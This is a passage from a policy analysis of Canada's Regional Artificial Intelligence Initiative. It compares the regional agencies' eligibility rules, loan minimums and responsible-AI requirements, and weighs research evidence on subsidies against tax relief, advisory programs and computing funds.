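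The exclusion of public health bodies is more debatable. Health is first on the national list of priority sectors, and British Columbia's health authority has already received RAII money, but a Quebec hospital can't apply. CED can still fund a company that develops AI for hospitals.

FedNor excludes "retail and service-based businesses", which presumably means businesses like restaurants and repair shops. Read literally, the exclusion could also cover many AI companies, since they often sell software as a service, but FedNor has a stream for commercializing AI. FedNor also keeps the readiness minimum at level 7, one above Quebec's. Unlike CED, it accepts municipalities.

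The agencies also differ on when costs begin to count. CED covers costs from the day a company applies, while PrairiesCan and FedNor can still cover costs from up to 12 months before the application.

In Quebec, CED may give priority to adoption projects from smaller businesses if money is short. Neither PrairiesCan nor PacifiCan has set a similar priority. This difference may matter a lot for the balance between selling AI and using it, because most of the larger first-round awards in southern Ontario and Alberta went to companies that sell AI.

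### Atlantic Canada's $1 million minimum

ACOA has moved in the opposite direction from PacifiCan, toward larger amounts. Its first-round awards were mostly small, but its new call is for loans of at least $1 million each. The 40 awards it announced in March 2026 totalled $8.5 million, so at most eight of them could have been that large.

A cannery that wanted to borrow $300,000 for a $600,000 camera system could apply in Quebec, northern or southern Ontario, the Prairies, or at the next intake in British Columbia, if it met the other conditions. In Atlantic Canada, it would have to borrow at least $1 million. ACOA names seafood processing as a promising sector for AI adoption, but few fish plants will want a first AI project large enough to need that loan.

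ACOA says it is looking for "high-impact" projects, and the usual arguments for funding larger projects apply. The agency can keep making small awards through REGI or open another RAII call later. For now, though, smaller Atlantic businesses have less access to the expanded program than they had to the original.

### The regional shares

The government has not published a regional split of the $500 million. EconoTimes noted after the Edmonton announcement that Ottawa had not specified the Prairie share, and ISED's national program page lists only the total.

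How the new money is split among the agencies could make a large difference. The table shows what each agency would receive if the money were divided as in the first RAII round, or as REGI funding was from 2018 to 2023, though neither column is a forecast.

| Region | At first-round RAII shares | At REGI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Western Canada (PrairiesCan and PacifiCan) | $165 million | $133 million |
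| Southern Ontario | $150 million | $103 million |
| Quebec | $96 million | $127 million |
| Atlantic Canada | $39 million | $119 million |
| Northern Ontario | $28–35 million | $14 million |
| The territories | $10 million | $4 million |

The first column adds up to slightly less than $500 million because the known first-round shares also added up to less than the first-round total. The split matters most to Atlantic Canada, which would get three times as much money under the REGI pattern. With $39 million, ACOA could make at most 39 loans at its current minimum size.

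The first-round shares are the better guess, because they are recent and belong to the same program. But the government might move money toward agencies that spent their first share quickly. The figures matter to applicants because PrairiesCan will stop taking applications early if it runs out of money, and a company in Regina can't judge how soon that might happen without knowing the agency's budget.

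### What "responsible" adoption requires

The government says the program will help businesses adopt AI "responsibly". CED describes this as using AI while respecting human rights and democratic values and supporting inclusive growth. The responsible-use requirements for applicants vary by agency.

FedDev Ontario set the most detailed requirements, in the rules for its 2024 round. Every adopter needed a plan to protect data, intellectual property and AI systems from attack, have people monitor the system regularly, and make someone accountable for its results. Companies using personal data had to collect it lawfully and with consent, take only what the project needed, and delete it properly afterwards. Where fairness was relevant, the system could not create or reinforce bias against particular groups.

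The cannery could meet these requirements fairly easily. Its cameras photograph tins, so the main risks are that someone hacks the production line or that the system passes damaged goods. A worker who checks samples would remove much of the risk from damaged goods. A company that wants AI to screen job applicants has a harder task, because the system handles personal data and may reject qualified people for bad reasons. The company would need to test the system on different groups and let a person overrule it. helloDarwin lists risk mitigation for responsible AI among the selection criteria for the stream now open, but it's unclear whether the full list of principles still applies.

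Other agencies ask for less, or ask for it differently:

- FedNor requires applicants to show, where appropriate, that they have considered regulation, ethical use, data security and privacy, and have dealt with any risks.
- PacifiCan assesses plans for responsible development and deployment, together with data security and governance. Its earlier rules made a responsible-AI strategy a condition of funding.
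- PrairiesCan wants a signed attestation with the first application and, according to its August guide, some knowledge of AI regulation.
- CED encourages responsible use without requiring it, although it may give priority to projects that include cybersecurity.
- ACOA sets no separate condition in its call, but it will help pay for responsible-AI measures as part of an adoption project.

An applicant with the same hiring tool could therefore need a detailed plan in one province but only have to state good intentions in another. PacifiCan says it may also use AI to help review applications, so AI could do the first review of an applicant's plan for human oversight.

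Enforcement after approval looks weak, at least on the Prairies. Companies there report on their progress at least twice a year, but none of the measures they must report covers errors, complaints, privacy breaches or bias. PrairiesCan could see from these reports that a funded company had doubled its sales and still not know that its AI system had treated people unfairly.

The Prairie guide was also out of date on the law. As of August 2026, it still gave Bill C-27 as an example of current or anticipated Canadian regulation, about 19 months after the bill had lapsed. The bill proposed a consumer privacy law, a law creating a privacy tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact AI systems. An applicant who followed the guide closely would have studied obligations that never took effect. The guide's other main example, the European Union's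 AI Act, is in force and matters to Prairie companies that sell AI in Europe.

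## After the announcement: objections, replies and evidence from similar programs

The October announcement seems to have caused little public argument. No opposition party, union or prominent economist appears to have singled out the program for criticism. A day after the announcement, Blake asked whether Ottawa could show economic benefits "instead of just telling Canadians how much taxpayer money it's handed out". Cole noted that AI literacy, workplace training and trust in AI still lag in Canada, and that the money comes as concern about AI safety rises.

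Business groups were focused on the federal budget of November 5 and mostly wanted tax changes, according to *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (McLauchlan, 2026). The Council of Canadian Innovators and several investor groups asked for a tax break on shares in young companies. They also wanted to let investors defer capital gains tax when they put the proceeds into another Canadian company. CFIB, the small-business association, wanted the small-business tax rate cut from 9% to 6% and applied to a company's first $700,000 of income instead of $500,000.

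These groups don't necessarily oppose the RAII, since many of their members could borrow from it. Potential borrowers have an obvious reason to support a program that offers cheap loans, and such a program has few organized opponents, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence of its quality.

Solomon's general defence is that AI will reshape the economy anyway and that the question is "whether Canada will capture the opportunity". He also described AI as a foundational technology in BetaKit's *Q&A: Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (2026). Both points are reasons to care about AI adoption, but they don't show that regional loans are a good way to increase it.

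### Whether subsidies raise productivity

As Blake objected, the official results don't show productivity gains. This is a fair test because ISED gives productivity as a purpose of the adoption funding. One reply is that most projects are unfinished and gains from a new technology often take years. But later results can show those gains only if the agencies measure productivity, and PrairiesCan's compulsory measures don't include it.

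Research on older subsidies gives some idea of what to expect. The best-known study, *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues, 2019), covers Regional Selective Assistance, a British program that paid part of the cost of investment projects in disadvantaged areas.

A simple comparison of funded and unfunded areas would be misleading, because the government chose areas that were already struggling. Criscuolo and colleagues got around this by using changes in European Union rules on which areas could receive aid. Some areas gained or lost eligibility because of a Europe-wide formula, whatever was happening to their own firms at the time. The main results were:

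- Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%.
- The whole effect came from small firms. Large firms took the money without expanding.
- Investment rose, but total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) did not.

The British program resembles the RAII in that officials chose the projects, firms paid much of the cost themselves, and applicants were supposed to need the help. But it mainly gave grants to manufacturers, only in poorer areas, and its purpose was to create or protect jobs. Since it was judged on jobs, it isn't very surprising that it produced jobs and not productivity. This is a concern for the RAII because its agencies also report jobs, sales and exports.

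Cerqua and Pellegrini's *Do subsidies to private capital boost firms' growth?* (2014) found much the same in Italy. It studied a program that ranked investment projects in poorer regions and funded those at the top of each list. Firms just above the cutoff are similar to firms just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. The subsidies increased investment, employment and sales but had a negligible effect on productivity.

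Both studies mainly cover ordinary investment. An AI system that inspects tins or plans deliveries is meant to save labour, so it could raise productivity where a bigger factory would not. But this kind of subsidy usually makes firms larger, and the technology alone is not enough reason to expect the RAII to do better.

Official Canadian evidence doesn't settle the matter. ACOA's 2023 evaluation drew heavily on the views of agency staff and funded organizations, and the RAII is too new for a useful comparison of funded firms with similar unfunded ones. Most of the productivity advantage that Li and Liu found among AI users disappeared when they compared similar firms, so comparing RAII borrowers with average businesses would probably overstate the program's benefits.

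### Paying for projects that would have happened anyway

The western agencies require costs to be "incremental." This rule keeps a company from charging its ordinary rent to the program, but does little to prevent the program from funding a project the company would have carried out without help.

The better defence is that most of the business funding is in loans, so a mistake costs less. Suppose an agency puts $1 million into a $2 million project. If the government borrows at 3% and recovers 90% of the money, a loan on PacifiCan's first-round terms costs taxpayers about $210,000, while a grant costs the full $1 million. The table shows the cost for each project that happens only because of the program.

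| Share of projects that needed the money | Cost per extra project, loans | Cost per extra project, grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | $210,000 | $1 million |
| Half | $420,000 | $2 million |
| A quarter | $840,000 | $4 million |
| A tenth | $2.1 million | $10 million |

The program can lend to many companies that don't need the money and still get additional investment at a tolerable price. If only a quarter of the companies needed the money, taxpayers would spend $840,000 for each extra $2 million project with loans, compared with $4 million with grants. If only a tenth needed it, even loans would cost taxpayers more than the value of the extra projects.

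The table makes loans look slightly better than they are because it keeps losses constant. Companies that can't borrow elsewhere are the most likely to need the program and the most likely to fail. An agency that does well on additionality should therefore expect more bad debts, and a very high repayment rate might mean that it is lending to companies that didn't need the program.

Some companies that receive funding might have invested anyway. Bronzini and Iachini (2014) examined this in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, using research grants in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. A committee scored the applications, and the region funded those above a fixed score. They compared firms on either side of that score and found no significant increase in investment overall. However, smaller firms increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not.

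*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found a different split in US Department of Energy grants to small technology companies. It compared companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly lost. An early grant of about US$150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and also increased patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of money. Later grants of about US$1 million had little measurable effect.

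Howell's explanation is that the first grant paid for a prototype that investors could judge. The RAII generally requires a working prototype before it helps a company sell AI, so its commercialization loans look more like the later American grants than the early ones. The comparison isn't exact, since the American program paid for research and the RAII also pays for marketing and production, but it counts against lending millions to AI companies that investors already like.

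### Small firms and the matching rule

Businesses usually have to cover at least half of a project's cost, and some agencies also set high minimums. Critics can reasonably say that these rules exclude the firms that most need help. Defenders can reply that a company with its own money at risk will plan more carefully, that secured funding prevents half-finished projects, and that very small firms can get help through non-profits.

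The British and Italian results strengthen the objection, since it was the smaller firms that responded to subsidies. But "small" in these studies includes factories with dozens of workers, so the results support lending to a machine shop with 30 employees more than to a bakery with three. They also make ACOA's new $1 million minimum look like a mistake.

Reaching much smaller businesses directly is difficult. In January 2022, Britain launched Help to Grow: Digital, which offered vouchers covering up to half the price of approved business software, to a maximum of £5,000. The government wanted to reach 100,000 small and medium-sized firms over three years, but closed the program in February 2023 because take-up was far lower than expected.

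Unlike RAII loans, the British vouchers were small, needed little paperwork and paid only for standard products, which the RAII mostly excludes. Their failure therefore isn't evidence against the RAII's custom projects. It does suggest that a lower price alone doesn't persuade small firms to adopt technology, which fits Canada, where most businesses without AI don't see a use for it. But the British list of approved products was short, and a wider choice might have attracted more firms.

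The Canada Digital Adoption Program, launched in 2022, was more similar to RAII. It had a planned budget of $4 billion and was meant to help up to 160,000 businesses. One part paid up to $15,000 toward an adviser who wrote a digital plan for the business, and BDC then offered an interest-free loan of up to $100,000 to carry it out. The government stopped taking applications for the advice grants in February 2024, two months before it budgeted the first RAII money.

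That program offered advice first and a loan afterwards, which makes sense for a hesitant business. The RAII expects a company to already have a project, a budget and proof of funds when it applies. A furniture maker that has never bought an AI system may need an adviser first.

### Whether officials choose well

Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded foundation that gave money to clean-technology companies, is a recent Canadian example of a funder choosing badly. In 2024 the Auditor General of Canada examined a sample of 58 of its projects and found that the foundation had awarded $59 million to 10 that were ineligible. The Auditor General also found 90 cases, connected to nearly $76 million in funding, in which the foundation had not followed its conflict-of-interest policies. The government then decided to move the foundation's programs to the National Research Council.

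Civil servants run the RAII, while the foundation had directors with interests in companies that sought its money, so conflicts of that sort should be less common in a regional agency. Funding ineligible projects is a more relevant risk, because several RAII rules depend on judgment. An official has to decide whether AI is "central" to a project, or whether a software package needs enough customization to qualify. The Auditor General does not appear to have audited the RAII.

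A defender can also say that officials don't need to find the next great company. The early American grants in Howell's study worked for companies near the cutoff, which officials must have had doubts about. Because the applicant has to raise the other half of the money, somebody else has usually looked at the project too.

But this last safeguard works against additionality. A company with sales, cash and respected investors is a safe choice, and also the most likely to go ahead without government support. The agencies can reduce failures by choosing such companies or reach more projects that need government support by accepting doubtful ones, but they can't fully do both. The rules of the first round leaned toward safer companies.

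### Trust and safety first

Another objection is that Canadians don't trust or understand AI enough for the government to be promoting it. Cole links to accounting firm KPMG's 2025 summary of a survey that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI systems. The RAII does little to improve either. CED, for example, excludes training-only projects.

The government's June strategy also funds safety, with $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a tenth of the new RAII money. The introduction to Department of Finance Canada's *Chapter 5: A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), part of the November budget, refers to "the safe and responsible use of artificial intelligence", but none of the four new measures it highlights mentions AI. The budget does fund digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign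 AI computing at the centre* (2026).

The objection doesn't show that Ottawa should move the $500 million. A research institute might struggle to spend ten times its budget well, and a loan to a cannery poses few of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. The objection is stronger against the program's conditions. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants can damage public trust, and the agencies set very different requirements for such companies. Applying FedDev Ontario's 2024 requirements at every agency would cost very little compared with the loans.

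### Tax relief

The November budget contained a large alternative to choosing projects one by one. Its "productivity mega deduction" lets businesses of any size deduct the full cost of most new investments, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026). Together with other reforms, it is supposed to cut the marginal effective tax rate on new business investment from 13% to 6.4%. This rate is the share of an investment's return that goes to taxes when the investment is only just worth making.

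A rough example shows how the deduction compares with an RAII loan. A profitable company that pays 26% tax buys a $600,000 camera system. Without the new rule, it would deduct $120,000 a year for five years, starting in the year of purchase.

1. Deducting everything at once saves $156,000 in tax immediately.
2. The five yearly deductions save $31,200 each. The total is also $156,000, but at 8% interest it is worth about $135,000 today.
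3. The company therefore gains about $21,000, or 3.6% of the cost.

At the 29% grant equivalent used earlier, an RAII loan of $300,000 for the same system would be worth about $87,000 to the company, or 14% of the cost. That is about four times as much as the deduction, but the company has to apply, wait and compete for the loan. Any company with taxable profits can take the deduction.

The deduction also has gaps for AI spending. Much of the cost of a custom system is wages and consultants' fees, which companies can often already deduct immediately. A start-up without profits gets no immediate tax saving. Some manufacturers had faster write-offs before November, because the previous budget reinstated accelerated deductions and allowed immediate ones for certain factory buildings, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Budget 2025 includes tax incentives to promote investment and innovation in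 Canada* (2025). Companies that would have invested anyway also get the deduction, so tax relief has an additionality problem too.

CFIB's proposed rate cut is even less connected to AI. A business with $200,000 of income would save $6,000 a year, whether it bought an AI system, paid a dividend or did nothing.

For AI developers, the more relevant measure is the federal tax credit for scientific research and experimental development, known as SR&ED. *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026) lists it near the top. There is good Canadian evidence that the credit works. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) examines a 2004 change that let more small firms claim it at a higher rate. The affected firms increased their research spending by 17% compared with firms whose eligibility didn't change. The effect was larger among firms that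 owed no tax and got the credit as a refund.

But research is only one step. A company can claim SR&ED for developing an inspection system but lack the money to sell it, and a cannery that installs the finished system may not be doing research at all. Grants and tax credits may also work better together. Bérubé and Mohnen (2009), in *Are Firms That Receive R&D Subsidies More Innovative?*, matched Canadian manufacturing plants that received both with similar plants that received only the credits. The plants with both introduced more new products and were more successful at commercializing them. Matching can't rule out that officials gave grants to the better firms, but the study is some of the most encouraging Canadian evidence for the commercialization half of the RAII.

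The budget's other big offer to technology companies was the Canada Growth Incentive. It responds to a US tax break on gains from shares in qualifying small companies, and the government says it will "level the playing field" for entrepreneurs, according to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026). *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and 'level playing field' with US* (Soltys, 2026) reports that technology and venture capital groups had asked for it. The incentive may help AI companies raise money, but it does not help businesses such as sawmills that want to use AI.

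### Advice, research support and government purchasing

Intensive advice can have large effects. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that didn't get the same help. These were large firms in a country where many factories were poorly managed, so a Canadian manufacturer should expect a smaller gain. Even so, the study is stronger evidence than anything available for AI adoption loans because it chose plants at random and measured productivity directly.

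Advice can also reach more businesses for the same money. The Toronto AI Business Catalyst could help about 15 businesses, at $32,000 each, for the price of one average RAII award. Most would get much less help than the Indian plants did, and some would learn that they don't need AI, which is useful to know before they borrow.

Besides AI Assist, the National Research Council has the long-running Industrial Research Assistance Program, which gives smaller firms technical advisers and funding for research and development. Both programs suit companies that still have technical problems to solve.

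Government purchasing could do more for a company whose product works but has few customers. A sale brings in revenue that doesn't have to be repaid and gives the company a customer it can point to when selling to others. In April 2026 the government announced a procurement program for small businesses. According to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*, one observer thought the program could help early-stage companies into a market they have found hard to enter, while the Council of Canadian Innovators said the wider economic update "came up short".

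*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the November budget added $1 billion for AI and other technology in federal departments. That is twice the new RAII money. The government also plans to cut the public service by 10% by 2029, so it has a strong reason to want this technology to save labour.

How much of this money goes to Canadian AI companies depends on the purchasing rules. Emily Osborne of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, found the idea promising but noted the lack of detail about the projects. Her test, in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (2026), is whether the money supports systems built in-house with Canadian providers. If departments mostly buy from large American firms, the fund will increase government use of AI but do little for commercialization in Canada.

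### The November budget and computing capacity

The budget also promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing in Canada. A data centre's size is often described in megawatts, which measure the electrical power it can use. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity available, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026).

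The government wants to use "backstops and offtake agreements" to attract private money. A backstop is a promise to cover a loss if somebody else fails to pay, and an offtake agreement is a promise to buy future output. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to Carney, told Scott that the plan aims to solve a chicken-and-egg problem. A data-centre developer needs firm commitments from customers before lenders will finance construction, and it prefers a large foreign company with good credit to a Canadian start-up that may not exist in three years.

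Suppose 20 start-ups each promise to buy $5 million of computing a year, and the government guarantees the whole $100 million. If all 20 survive, Ottawa pays nothing. If five fail, it has to find other buyers for their share or pay up to $25 million a year. As with RAII loans, the cost to taxpayers depends mainly on how many young companies fail.

The guarantee could support far more investment than the RAII. The telecom company Bell plans a $50 billion buildout that includes a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. If most of that money is for the data centre, 500 megawatts at the same rate would cost around $20 billion, or about 40 times the new RAII funding. Private investors would presumably pay for most of it.

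Ottawa announced a similar program in December 2024, committing $15 billion in financing for data centres. The money was supposed to lead to $45 billion in projects, but the program never launched, according to The Logic. By the 2025 budget, officials were already discussing offtake agreements. The 500 megawatts should therefore count as an intention until the government signs contracts.

The main federal measures now compare like this:

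| Measure | What it mainly supports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RAII | Selling AI and using it in business | $700 million |
| AI Compute Access Fund | Computing for smaller AI developers | $1 billion |
| Technology fund for federal departments | Using AI in government | $1 billion |
| 500-megawatt pledge | New data-centre capacity | Not stated |

The government also opened applications in April for a separate public supercomputing program, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

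According to the table of contents of Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), the part on regional business support takes up less than a page, while the mega deduction gets about four. This doesn't mean the budget neglected adoption, since Solomon had announced the RAII money only three weeks earlier. Another heading describes AI investment and adoption as "accelerating". If the government believes that adoption is already speeding up, it makes sense to put new effort into computing, where Canadian companies say they face a shortage. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told Scott.

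The Compute Access Fund's terms also differ from the RAII's. Solomon opened the fund's next phase on November 26, adding the $700 million promised in June (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). The fund will pay up to 80% of a company's computing costs if the company buys from a sovereign provider (BetaKit, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). At that rate, a company would pay $100,000 for $500,000 of computing. For a $500,000 AI project under the RAII, it would have to put up $250,000 itself and usually repay the other $250,000.

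"Sovereign" here means Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, treats this definition as a clue to the government's wider thinking. Solomon defended both the RAII and the computing fund by appealing to Canadian control, but only the computing fund pays companies more for choosing a Canadian supplier.

More computing will mostly help companies that develop AI. A cannery's camera system needs little computing once its model is trained, and the owner's problems are more likely to be old equipment, missing data and staff without the right skills. Most of the larger RAII awards in southern Ontario and Alberta also went to AI developers, so the same companies could benefit from both programs. The computing fund's current call is for health and life sciences companies and closes on January 4, 2027, according to Telecompaper's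 *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Health is also a priority sector for the RAII, and Blake gives January 19 as the deadline in southern Ontario, so a medical AI company in Toronto could apply to both programs, with deadlines about two weeks apart.
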